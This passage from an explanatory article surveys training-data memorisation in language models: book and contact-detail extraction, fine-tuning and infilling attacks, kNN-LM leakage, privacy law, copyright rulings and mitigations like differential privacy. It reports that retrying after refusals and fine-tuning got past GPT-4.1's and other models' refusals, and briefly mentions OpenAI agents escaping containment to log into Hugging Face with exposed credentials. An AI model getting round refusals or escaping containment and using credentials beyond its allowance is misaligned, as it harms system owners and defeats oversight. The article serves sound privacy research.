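| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

The researchers counted only long, near-exact matches that appeared in the same order as in the book. A program found exact matches between the output and the book, joined those separated by only a few words, and discarded any block with fewer than 100 matching words. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models, and none of the models could continue its opening. Memorisation is the only plausible explanation for matches thousands of words long.

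The models reproduced much less of most other books, and in most experiments the share was 10% or lower. Claude reproduced at least 94% of four books: the Harry Potter novel, *1984*, and two that are out of copyright, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. None of the models could continue the opening of *The Duchess War*. But even a small share of a long book can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok reproduced was about 3,700 words.

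The researchers tuned the settings separately for each model and report single runs, so the table can't be used to rank the models by how much they have memorised. GPT-4.1 scored only 4% because it refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers recovered more when they restarted at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals, so the refusals had hidden text that the model's weights contained.

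Cooper and others had already extracted nearly all of the same Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B. Because they had the model's weights, they could also control how the program searched for continuations.

These results are more relevant to copyright than to privacy, because famous novels probably appear in the training data many times, in full copies and in quotations, while a private letter may appear only once. The four models date from 2025, and companies often change their models and filters, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

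#### A disputed result on fine-tuned models

Some companies let customers fine-tune their models, and fine-tuning can undo the training that makes a chatbot refuse some requests. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into prose. They gave the models summaries of excerpts from books outside the fine-tuning data and reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. In one set of tests, they fine-tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami and recovered text by more than 30 other authors, so the models can't have learned that text during fine-tuning.

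The 85–90% figure counts every run of five or more matching words, pooled over 100 outputs for each excerpt. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026), who also co-wrote the January study, argues that this isn't a valid measure because five words can easily match by chance. The summaries also supplied names, events and some of the book's own phrases, which a capable model could reassemble. In 24 of the 243 results, the reported share was between 20% and 51% even though no single output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words in a row.

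Liu and colleagues ran controls for chance matches with unrelated books, but these don't test whether the models reassembled words from the summaries. Cooper recommends running the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained.

Liu and colleagues also break their results down by length. In the tests on other authors, the outputs matched an average of 48.5% of a book, but only 5.6% of the matching words, or roughly 3% of an average book, were in runs of 50 or more. The share in long runs was much higher for a few books. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games* in runs of at least 50 words, and the longest run in any output was over 460 words. Cooper accepts the long runs as genuine extraction.

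Fine-tuning brings out memorised text that a chatbot would not otherwise output, but for most books it brings out far less than the headline figure suggests. The extraction was also expensive. Cooper estimates that the outputs from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, and putting the fragments in order would require a copy of the book.

### Contact details and prompts in other languages

Nazare and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could recover contact details from English training text using prompts translated into French, Italian, Spanish and German. A web search for a sample of the translations found no copies, so the models had probably never seen them.

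GPT-J, which was built mainly for English, produced 726 correct email addresses from the English prompts and 121 from the French ones. Qwen2.5 7B, a multilingual model, produced 328 and 210. The drop was proportionally larger for phone numbers, from 495 to 18 for GPT-J and from 285 to 54 for Qwen.

Some of the email matches may be guesses rather than memorised text, because an address often contains its owner's name, which stays the same in translation. Phone numbers are much harder to guess, so the 54 that Qwen produced from French prompts are better evidence that details memorised in one language can be recovered with prompts in another.

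The exact wording of a prompt mattered more than its language. When the researchers paraphrased the English prompts, the number of email addresses and social media handles recovered fell to between a quarter and a third of the original number. With paraphrases in other languages, it fell to about a tenth. A company that tests its model only in English could miss some leaks, but an attacker who doesn't know the original wording is at a large disadvantage in any language.

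### Why fine-tuning on private records is riskier

Pretraining text comes mostly from the web, so a phone number that a model leaks may already be public. But organisations often fine-tune models on their own records, such as patients' notes or customers' messages. As with image generators, the small size of these datasets adds to the risk, and developers often train on the same data several times. Fine-tuning also comes last, so there is less later training to weaken what the model has memorised.

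*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) found that secrets that appeared a few times near the end of fine-tuning were sometimes memorised better than secrets that appeared much more often near the beginning. This is only indirect support for the argument about pretraining, because the study compared different points within fine-tuning.

#### How many repetitions it takes

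Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how often a contact detail must appear before an attacker can recover it. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to 75,000 ordinary examples, with 1 to 50 copies of each, and trained adapters for four small models. The attacker knew the text just before each detail.

Two of the models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, leaked more than half of the details that appeared ten times (64% and 88%). Gemma 3 1B leaked almost none at ten copies, 8% at 20 and 62% at 50. VaultGemma 1B, which Google pretrained with differential privacy, leaked 46% at 50 copies. Its privacy guarantee covers the pretraining data but not records added later.

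Different details appeared at each frequency, so Noor and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 with the same 50 details every time. The model reproduced none of them when they appeared once, 36% when they appeared five times and 90% at ten times. Training went through the data three times, so ten copies meant 30 exposures. One person's email signature could easily appear that often in a company's correspondence.

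The researchers also checked whether statistical tests could predict which details an attacker would recover. A score based on the model's loss ranked a recovered detail above an unrecovered one 69% of the time. A membership inference score did so only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. A company that used membership inference to find the records most at risk of extraction would therefore miss many of them.

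#### Why there is no safe number of copies

Noor and colleagues' models had between 1 and 2 billion weights, and larger models may need fewer repetitions. The format of the data also matters. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned models to rewrite emails that ended with a secret four-digit code. When the original email in the prompt included the code, the model learned to copy it and could hardly ever recall it when the code was later missing from the prompt, even after many repetitions. When only the answer included the code, the model could reduce its loss only by memorising it, and recall could become reliable.

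Noor and colleagues used this second, riskier format. A customer's address might therefore be safer in a dataset where the model only has to copy it from the customer's message.

Whether a model memorises a record also depends on the other records in the dataset. In one experiment by Schwarzschild and colleagues, codes that appeared only twice showed clear signs of memorisation when other codes appeared up to 64 times. When every code appeared twice, those signs disappeared. A developer therefore can't assume that records repeated fewer than some fixed number of times are safe.

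### Diffusion language models

Most language models write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order, so it can use the text on both sides of a gap.

Luo and colleagues found that diffusion language models leak much less personal data than ordinary language models when the attacker supplies only the text that precedes the data. They also found that exact recovery is more likely when the diffusion model fills in fewer tokens at each step. The model chooses the tokens within a step independently of one another, so it may produce two halves of a phone number that are each plausible but don't belong together. With more steps, it can use the first half to choose the second. They proved that adding steps always makes exact recovery more likely if the order of filling is fixed and additional correct context never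 makes the right answer less likely.

An attacker can recover missing training text more effectively with the text on both sides of it. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) imagine a hospital or company that has to publish its records with personal details blacked out. An attacker who can query a model trained on the original records could ask it to fill in those details.

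They tested this on two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and an ordinary model, LLaMA 2, after fine-tuning each on 10,000 emails from Enron employees. LLaMA 2 can't fill gaps directly, so they had it generate 16 candidates and picked the one that best fitted the text after the gap. The table gives the share of email addresses recovered:

| Model | Text before the gap only | Text on both sides |
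|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (left to right) | 35.9% | 49.9% |
| LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | 16.3% | 40.5% |
| Dream 7B (diffusion) | 2.9% | 10.8% |

Before fine-tuning, LLaDA recovered only 1.4% of the addresses when given the text on both sides, so nearly all the leakage came from the fine-tuning data. Further training as a chatbot reduced leakage of email addresses but hardly affected leakage of phone numbers. Diffusion models are therefore much less private than tests that give only the preceding text suggest, although the ordinary model still leaked the most addresses.

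### Combining a language model with a datastore

A kNN-LM is a language model that also looks up stored text, so it allows a direct comparison between neural networks and nearest-neighbour storage. Its datastore has an entry for every position in a collection of text. Each entry pairs an embedding of the words up to that position with the token that came next. To predict a token, the program computes an embedding of the current text, finds the k entries with the closest embeddings and gives more weight to closer ones. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, give the formula as

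p(y | x) = λ p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y | x),

where x is the text so far, y is a possible next token, p_LM is the network's own prediction and λ sets how much the datastore counts. The datastore's prediction, p_kNN, gives each neighbour a weight of exp(−d/t), where d is its distance and t is a constant, and divides by the total.

Suppose the text so far is "Her extension is", t is 1, and the three nearest entries are at distances 1, 2 and 4. The closest was followed by "7" and the other two by "3". The weights are 0.37, 0.14 and 0.02, so the datastore gives "7" a probability of 71%. If the network alone gives "7" a probability of 10% and λ is 0.4, the combined probability is

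0.4 × 0.71 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.34.

A single stored record has more than tripled the chance that the model outputs the right digit.

#### Which leaks more

Huang and colleagues used the Enron emails as private data and GPT-2 as the network. They put the emails in the datastore, fine-tuned the network on them, or did both, and then attacked each resulting system using only queries. One attack tried to extract phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses, and the other tried to extract whole passages. They counted a passage as recovered if it was similar enough to a real email.

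They measured prediction quality by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| System | Perplexity | Contact details and web addresses recovered | Passages recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public network only | 30.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Network fine-tuned on the emails | 20.63 | 28 | 620 |
| Public network with the emails in a datastore | 18.41 | 35 | 591 |
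| Fine-tuned network with the emails in a datastore | 16.12 | 54 | 656 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that a private datastore is riskier than fine-tuning on the same data, but their evidence is mixed. The datastore leaked seven more personal items than the fine-tuned network, but five of those were web addresses, and it leaked 29 fewer passages. Combining the two gave the best predictions and the most leakage.

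The two kinds of storage differ much more for someone who has the files. A network has room for only a small part of a large training set, while the datastore contains every token of the emails, and anyone with the file can read the text if the entries are in their original order. As with any k-NN model, the operator can remove a person's messages by deleting their entries, provided the network was never trained on them.

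When Huang and colleagues increased k, which reduces the influence of any one record, predictions improved and leakage fell. Increasing λ also improved predictions but increased leakage.

#### What the remedies cost

Huang and colleagues replaced the contact details in both the datastore and the fine-tuning data. This stopped all the leaks that their attack had found, and perplexity rose only from 16.12 to 16.38 when the replacements were random public details. When they cleaned only the datastore, the attack still recovered between 16 and 23 items if the network that processed the user's prompt had been trained on the original emails.

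Whole passages were much harder to protect, because any part of an email might be private. The researchers tried several changes to the fine-tuned network with a private datastore:

| Change | Perplexity | Passages recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.12 | 656 |
| Public text in the datastore instead of emails | 21.46 | 561 |
| The same, with a network fine-tuned on both public and private text | 21.10 | 601 |
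| Public datastore, with a public network for the user's prompt | 31.57 | 54 |
| Public datastore and public network throughout | 33.60 | 0 |

The systems in the second and third rows still leak most of the passages, and both predict worse than the fine-tuned network does without a datastore (20.63). The systems in the last two rows leak little or nothing, but they predict worse than the original public network (30.28), so protecting the passages in this experiment removed all the benefit of the private emails.

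#### Documents in the prompt

Unlike a kNN-LM, many current retrieval systems search for relevant documents and add them to a chatbot's prompt. Huang and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other designs. When documents are in the prompt, the main risk is that the model copies them into its answer. Schwarzschild and colleagues didn't study retrieval, but their models could reproduce a code from the prompt even when they couldn't recall it from their weights.

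A chatbot that searches a company's files can reveal a document it has never memorised, if the search adds that document to the prompt of someone who isn't allowed to read it. The company can prevent this by checking each user's permissions before the search.

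## Who is harmed, and whether the law treats a model as stored data

Memorised data can harm someone even if a model never outputs their record. How serious the harm is depends on what the information is, who gets it and whether they could have found it more easily elsewhere.

### How memorised data can harm people

A stranger can use someone's phone number to harass them, or their credit card or social security number to steal from them. Researchers have recovered both kinds of information from language models. According to Rijo's *Explaining regurgitation* (2026), the passages Carlini and others extracted from GPT-2 included personal contact details. Carlini, Liu and colleagues recovered three real card or social security numbers from models they had trained on Enron employees' emails.

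A model can also expose someone by revealing that their record was in its training data. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a model was trained on a hospital's data, membership shows that the person was a patient there. It also reveals the diagnosis if all the patients had the same illness.

Membership tests also make mistakes, which can harm people who were never in the data. In the earlier example, a model was trained on 1,000 people from a city of 100,000, and an attack with LiRA's error rates flagged 84 of the 1,000 along with 99 people who weren't in the data. If the 1,000 were patients with a stigmatised illness, an employer who acted on the list would harm more people without the illness than with it. In RC Trust's *When language models remember too much*, the researcher Ivan Habernal cautions that membership inference can provide evidence but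 not definitive proof.

#### Leaked DNA

People can change a leaked password but not their DNA. Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, studied models that treat DNA as text written in four letters. They point out that a few hundred genetic variants, checked against consumer genealogy databases, are enough to identify most people. Close relatives share many variants, so a leak can also expose parents, siblings and children who never agreed to share their DNA.

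Nemecek and colleagues trained four models on small sets of 1,000 sequences, to which they added 100 random 64-letter canaries. From a small model built for the study, they recovered about a tenth of the canaries that appeared once and 88–100% of those that appeared 20 times. From Evo, a model with 7 billion weights, they report recovering every canary, even those that appeared once, whenever the rest of the training data was real DNA.

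The result for Evo may overstate the danger. Evo's average perplexity on these canaries was about 2.5, where 4 means random guessing among the four letters and 1 means certainty, so many of its predictions were uncertain. The researchers also gave the model the start of each canary and ranked the true sequence among other candidates, which is easier than recovering a stranger's DNA without already knowing any of it.

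Extraction recovered only 12–15% of the canaries from a third model, DNABERT-2, but the membership test worked about as well on it as on most of the others. The test's AUC was between 0.70 and 0.79 across all the models and datasets, clearly better than chance but not reliable. A developer who tested DNABERT-2 only for extraction would have underestimated how much it leaks.

#### Information that moves to a new setting

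Information can cause harm even if it isn't secret. KC and colleagues draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that passing on information violates privacy when doing so breaks the norms of the setting in which people shared it. A patient who describes symptoms to get health advice doesn't expect them to appear in an email to a colleague.

The Enron emails are a real example of information moving from one setting to another. Employees wrote them to colleagues and friends, and a US regulator later published them. Someone can now use a language model trained on those emails to get an employee's address without looking at the regulator's files.

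A model may also supply a name that somebody has deliberately removed from a text. Habernal notes that a model may identify the person in an anonymised text because it saw the original during training and recalls the name, although poor anonymisation is the more obvious explanation. The person is exposed in either case, so even good anonymisation may not protect them.

#### Small leaks that add up

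DNA with no name attached can still be traced to a person. Nemecek and colleagues cite research showing that a genealogy database covering about 2% of a population is enough to find a third cousin or closer relative for nearly anyone in that population. If a model trained on cancer patients leaked enough of one patient's DNA for such a search, someone could use the database to find the patient's family, and public records could narrow the search to one person. The description of the training data would then reveal that this person had cancer.

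KC and colleagues call a privacy harm "compositional" if it meets three conditions: every step is lawful on its own, the harm would not have happened if any step had been missing, and the chain as a whole breaks the norms of the setting where the person first shared the information, with a real effect on that person.

One example is a cancer survivor who has a legal right not to tell insurers about the illness. The survivor tells a chatbot that they fear the cancer will return, and later asks the same chatbot to help fill in an insurance form. The chatbot's draft doesn't mention cancer, but refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. The insurer's software then rates the survivor as a higher risk. A regulator who examined only the chatbot company or only the insurer might find nothing wrong.

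This case is hypothetical, and the information comes from the chatbot's memory feature. Users can usually view and delete the notes such a feature keeps, but nobody can do the same with information in a model's weights. The example is a good reason to examine the whole chain, but it isn't evidence that memorised training data causes this kind of harm. If the first step were an attack on a model's weights, it might be unlawful, and then the chain would no longer meet KC and colleagues' definition.

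### How the risk compares with web searches and data breaches

The contact details from GPT-2 and the card numbers from the Enron emails belonged to real people. But these experiments measured what researchers could extract from the models, not whether anyone later suffered fraud, harassment or discrimination. Nemecek and colleagues planted the sequences they recovered, and KC and colleagues made a legal argument without an experiment. This work is strong evidence that models can expose people, but it doesn't show how often the exposure leads to harm.

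A sceptic could say that attackers have better options than a language model. A web search finds a public phone number in seconds and shows where it came from, while a language model may make one up. A data breach also yields far more. When Nazare and colleagues gave GPT-J the exact text that preceded each of 4,695 email addresses, they recovered 15.5% of the addresses, whereas a thief with a copy of the file would have had all of them.

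KC and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 that supports the sceptic. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents got past their containment and used exposed credentials to log in to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. They obtained a small amount of private information, which came from those systems and not from a model's weights.

Models also seem to reproduce long passages very rarely in ordinary use. Rijo reports that an expert for OpenAI searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for text from news organisations that were suing the company. The expert found 24 verbatim matches, or about one in 830,000 conversations, and the news organisations' experts found similarly low rates. The experts were searching for news articles, so they wouldn't have counted a private person's phone number. An attacker also tries much harder than an ordinary user. The news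 organisations' experts used more than 250 million prompts and obtained parts of just under 2.6% of the works.

The comparison with a web search is convincing for information that is still public. It is much weaker for a company's private records, because search engines don't have them, and fine-tuning on such records carries the highest risk of extraction. It also fails for a web page that its owner has taken down, since removing the page doesn't change a model already trained on it. The comparison with a data breach fits open-weight models poorly, because anyone can download them without breaking in.

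### Whether weights contain personal data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information is personal data if it concerns a person who has been or could be identified. A k-NN model built from patients' records contains personal data because it stores the records. European regulators have disagreed about whether a neural network's weights also contain personal data.

#### The Hamburg view

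In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information concluded that language models store no personal data. A name such as "Mia Müller" enters the model as the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". After training, the weights reflect how such fragments relate to one another, for example that "ller" often follows "Mü". The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but these serve to identify or describe a particular person or their property. The Commissioner argues that tokens and the relationships between them don't do this.

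A model can contain information about a person even if no single fragment in it does, just as a text file can contain a diagnosis although no single letter does. This depends on whether someone can recover the right fragments in the right order, and extraction experiments show that this is sometimes possible.

The Hamburg Commissioner also rejects a comparison with encrypted files, arguing that no key could restore the complete training data from the weights. The weights are indeed far too small to hold all of it, but a person whose record is extracted is exposed even if the rest of the data cannot be recovered.

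A better argument is that identifying someone from a model may take too much effort. Under EU case law, information counts as personal data only if someone could identify the person it concerns by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. The Hamburg Commissioner points out that extraction takes expertise and time, that outsiders need the training data to check whether an output is genuine, and that bypassing a developer's safeguards may be a crime in Germany. Researchers had reported an attack that cost only $200, but that covered the 25 million queries, not the expertise or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

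This was a reasonable argument in 2024, but extraction has become easier since. Ahmed and colleagues recovered most of a novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro for $2.44, and someone who has downloaded a model doesn't have to get past a company's filters. An attacker also doesn't always need the training data to check what they extract, because they can check a phone number by dialling it. The argument is still partly right about private details that appeared once in a huge dataset, which remain hard to extract.

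The Hamburg Commissioner cites Denmark's data protection authority, which compared a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results. But aggregated results can reveal whose data they include. Nemecek and colleagues recount a study that detected individuals in pooled DNA samples, including people who contributed as little as 0.1% of the DNA. The US National Institutes of Health responded by restricting public access to aggregate genetic data.

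Other German regulators were more cautious. A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI* summarises October 2024 guidance in which the state's authority noted that data encoded as numbers may still identify a person. Providers must therefore assess whether third parties could receive personal data as output. The law firm Vischer (2024) takes a middle position. It regards the prompt as the means of identification, so whether a model contains personal data depends on how likely users of a particular application are to enter a prompt that elicits it.

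#### The European Data Protection Board's test

In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which ensures that the GDPR is applied consistently, whether a trained model always counts as anonymous. The Board answered no in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It said personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if nobody designed the model to reproduce that data.

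Under the Board's test, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of someone obtaining it through queries, deliberately or by accident, are both insignificant. Regulators must consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Some models can't pass, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice.

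The likelihood of extraction must be insignificant "for any data subject", meaning every person in the data, so a low average rate is not enough. A model isn't anonymous if it has memorised one patient's rare diagnosis and an attacker could realistically extract it, even if everyone else's data is safe.

The EDPB also tells regulators to consider direct access to the weights and the risk of accidental disclosure, so a developer can't rely only on filters in its online service. Other relevant factors include how the developer releases the model, what else an attacker might know, and what technology is available. The legal status of the same weights could therefore change over time, for example because the developer publishes them or researchers invent a better attack.

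The additional information can matter a great deal. In the two-weight clinic model, the weight of −2 is evidence that someone with the rare gene variant was ill. By the EDPB's reasoning, the model would probably contain personal data in a town where everyone knows the only carrier, but it might not in a country with thousands of carriers.

The Board's test fits the technical evidence much better than a general claim that weights do or don't contain personal data, but it is harder to apply. The EDPB didn't say what probability is "insignificant", and left regulators to assess each model from the developer's documentation. Researchers can measure the success of known attacks, but no experiment can rule out every method that someone might reasonably use.

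### What this means for the right to erasure

Suppose a chatbot gives a stranger a man's home address. On the Hamburg view, he can ask the company that runs the chatbot to delete personal data about him from its inputs and outputs, but that right does not extend to the model itself. The company might be able to meet his request with a filter that blocks the address.

Under the EDPB's approach, a model isn't anonymous if someone can realistically obtain the address from it. The GDPR then applies to the model, and the man's right to erasure can in principle extend to the weights. A filter might not be enough, because the address would still be available to anyone with direct access to the weights.

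That leaves open how the company should carry out the deletion, because a neural network has no database row to remove. KC and colleagues conclude that it is unclear how people can exercise their rights over information in weights "in a complete and technically meaningful way". They regard memorisation itself as processing that needs a legal justification, and they consider the harm more serious when the information is easier to obtain or use elsewhere.

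The two views also differ on what happens when a company uses a model that another developer trained unlawfully. The Hamburg Commissioner holds that the developer alone is responsible for the violation and that using the model remains lawful. The EDPB says that if the model still contains personal data, the company must carry out an appropriate check on whether it was developed lawfully, which should be more thorough when the risks are higher. It adds that if the developer has made the model anonymous, the earlier violation should not affect later use. Developers therefore have a strong reason to test whether personal data can be extracted from their models and to document the results.

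### Copyright rulings on whether weights contain a copy

Courts have faced a similar question in copyright cases about songs and photographs. In 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled on a claim against OpenAI by GEMA, a German organisation that manages songwriters' rights, over the lyrics of nine songs. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and held that this was a reproduction under copyright law. It ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany.

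OpenAI had argued that the weights reflect patterns from the whole training set and that nobody could point to the part that represents a particular song. The court considered this irrelevant. An MP3 file also alters the music it stores and leaves some information out, but it still counts as a copy. The court also accepted a comparison with a type of JPEG image that scatters information across the file.

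GEMA had obtained the lyrics with simple prompts that asked for the words of a named song. OpenAI replied that a user can get a model to produce almost anything, and demonstrated this with a riddle of 13 questions whose answers formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought the riddle supported GEMA's case. OpenAI's questions had led the model to each word, while GEMA's prompts had supplied little more than a title, so the rest of the lyrics must have come from the model.

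*Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that an exception for text and data mining covered copies made while preparing the training data, but not those in the model. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025 (MME, 2026), and the case summary lists the appeal as pending at Munich's higher regional court. In *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, Preiss and Hersey (2025) expected the company to challenge the finding that memorisation counts as reproduction.

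The same Munich court applied this reasoning to the music generator Suno in July 2026 and ruled against it (LG München I (2026)). Suno argued that a copy requires a stable stored state from which someone can reproduce the work repeatedly, and that a raised probability of a similar output isn't enough. The court held that the weights are such a state, and that a copy exists even if perceiving the work would require full access to them. It considered the probability of an output relevant only to the factual question of whether the model has memorised the song.

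That factual question needs careful evidence. GEMA's side entered the same prompt 176 times for one song and, by its own account, selected the output that showed the infringement most strikingly. Picking the closest of 176 outputs makes an accidental resemblance more likely. Comparisons with similar songs outside the training data would therefore be as useful to a court as to researchers.

London's High Court reached the opposite conclusion about an image generator in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), holding that Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, researchers had recovered about a hundred training images from one version of Stable Diffusion. The ruling doesn't decide whether the weights contain a copy of any of those images.

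In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, the law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper write that US courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy. They think courts applying current law will most likely find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract, but they consider this unsatisfying as policy. The article discloses that Lemley previously represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases.

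The choice of test could greatly affect how much memorised text counts as a copy. By Cooper and colleagues' measures, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% was extractable word for word. If a copy must be easy to extract, most of the memorised text might not count. The Munich court accepts that a copy can be difficult to access, but it isn't clear whether it would call a passage perceptible if nobody could realistically get the model to output it.

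The Munich rulings weaken the Hamburg Commissioner's claim that training turns texts into general patterns, because the court found particular works in the weights. They don't settle whether weights contain personal data. A model might be anonymous under the EDPB's test if a phone number is extremely hard to extract from it, but a song that is equally hard to extract could still be a copy under the Munich rulings. The GDPR can also apply where copyright doesn't, because a model can disclose personal data, such as someone's diagnosis, without copying any text.

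## Ways to limit memorisation and to delete a person's data

A developer can limit memorisation before training, during training or when the model answers a query. If someone asks for their data to be deleted, the developer also has to remove what the model has retained from it. With a neural network, this is harder than limiting memorisation at any of those three stages.

### Cleaning the data before training

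Repeated text is much easier to extract, so a simple first step is to keep only one copy of each document. *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 finding by Kandpal and others that this can substantially reduce the risk of extraction. It also cites newer work by Shilov and others, in which models still memorised a text from approximate copies, which a program that looks only for exact copies would miss.

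The same personal detail can also appear in documents that aren't copies of one another. If 50 different emails have the same phone number in their signatures, removing duplicate emails leaves all 50. Developers also repeat some text on purpose. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on the privately trained model of that name, describes sampling some sources more heavily than others, so a single document could appear up to seven times.

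Software can also find and replace personal details, as Huang and colleagues did successfully with the contact details in the Enron emails. But such software looks for fixed categories such as names and phone numbers, so it can miss other details that identify someone, such as a patient's unusual prescription.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on 5,000 artificial patient records. They added 100 canary records, each with an invented medicine such as "Mabsartinib", and repeated each canary between 1 and 64 times. They fine-tuned two open-weight models and then measured the probability each model gave to the invented name after the rest of the record.

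OpenAI's Privacy Filter replaced the names and addresses in the records but left the medicines. Models trained on the filtered records generally leaked the medicines about as readily as models trained on the original records. This leak is less serious because an attacker would still need to work out whose medicine it was, but someone who already knew a patient's other illnesses and prescriptions might be able to do so.

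#### Synthetic data

Another option is to train on invented records that resemble the real ones. Zhao and colleagues had a language model rewrite every record before training. When instructed to paraphrase and keep every medical fact, the model kept the name, address and invented medicine, Mabsartinib, of the paper's example patient. When instructed to replace anything rare enough to identify the patient, it changed the name, birthday and address, and replaced Mabsartinib with a real drug, imatinib.

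The second instruction gave the best balance between prediction and privacy of all the methods in the study. Models trained on the rewritten records predicted unseen records almost as well as models trained on the originals, and leaked much less. When GPT-5.5 did the rewriting, the protection held even for canaries with 64 copies.

Imatinib, the drug in the example, treats leukaemia, but the patient has high blood pressure and tooth decay. A model trained on many such substitutions might learn false medicine. The study measured how well models predicted records, not whether they gave sound medical answers. The rewriter also has to read the original records. A hospital that used GPT-5.5 would have to send them to OpenAI, where five of the paper's six authors work. The small open-weight rewriter, which the hospital could run itself, protected patients less well.

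Rewriting comes with no mathematical guarantee, so a developer has to test the result. Zhao and colleagues found that a language model's privacy ratings of the rewritten records closely tracked later leakage, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The quality ratings were misleading, because higher-rated records tended to produce worse models.

### Limiting each record's effect during training

Zhao and colleagues also tested Goldfish, a method that leaves the records unchanged but skips about a quarter of the tokens when it computes the loss. The model isn't trained to predict the skipped tokens, so it should be unable to recite a long passage without errors. On the patient records, Goldfish preserved accuracy but protected the medicines poorly. The name of an invented medicine is only a few tokens long, and the model still trains on most of those tokens.

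#### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is stricter, because it limits the effect that any single record can have on the result. Let S and S′ be two datasets that differ in one record. As Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Private Prediction*, set out the definition, a training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set O of possible outputs,

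P(A(S) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × P(A(S′) ∈ O) + δ.

The output can be all of the model's weights, so the limit applies even to someone who downloads the model. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. The δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions, which we can ignore here.

To see what a value of ε means, take the earlier city of 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom are in the training data. Before looking at the model, an attacker gives each resident a 1% chance of being one of them. The table shows the most that the attacker could learn:

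| ε | e^ε | Most members an attack could find at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Highest chance of membership the attacker could infer for a resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 148 | 14.8% | 60% |
| 8 | 2,981 | almost 100% | 97% |

Researchers often use values of ε between 5 and 8 for language models, which give only a weak guarantee. LiRA found 8.4% of the members at this false-positive rate in an image network with no protection, and a guarantee of ε = 5 wouldn't rule out that result. But the limit must hold for every possible record and every possible attack, including one by someone who already knows all the other records. Actual attacks on privately trained models usually achieve far less than the limit allows.

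#### How DP-SGD works

The standard method of private training is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It changes ordinary training in four ways:

1. It takes a random batch of training examples and computes each example's gradient separately.
2. It clips each gradient, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a limit C down to length C.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to the total before changing the weights. The noise has a standard deviation of σC, where σ is a setting that the developer chooses.
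4. It keeps an account of the privacy cost of every step, which gives the total ε.

The two-weight clinic model shows why this works. Suppose C and σ are both 1. On the first step, each of the 99 healthy patients pushes the weights by (1, 0), which has length 1, so clipping leaves it unchanged. The patient with the rare gene variant pushes them by (−1, −1), which has length 1.41, so clipping shrinks it to (−0.71, −0.71). The pushes add up to 98.3 for the first weight and −0.71 for the second. Noise with a typical size of 1 barely changes 98.3 but easily hides −0.71. The model still learns that most patients are healthy, but learns almost nothing about the patient with the variant.

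Larger batches help in differentially private training because the summed gradients grow while the added noise stays the same size. VaultGemma's training used batches of about 518,000 passages and a noise multiplier (σ) of 0.61.

#### Clipping without noise

Clipping costs little accuracy, so it would be convenient if it were enough on its own. Noor and colleagues tested this with their 800 planted contact details. They trained each model three times, which gave 2,400 chances to extract a detail:

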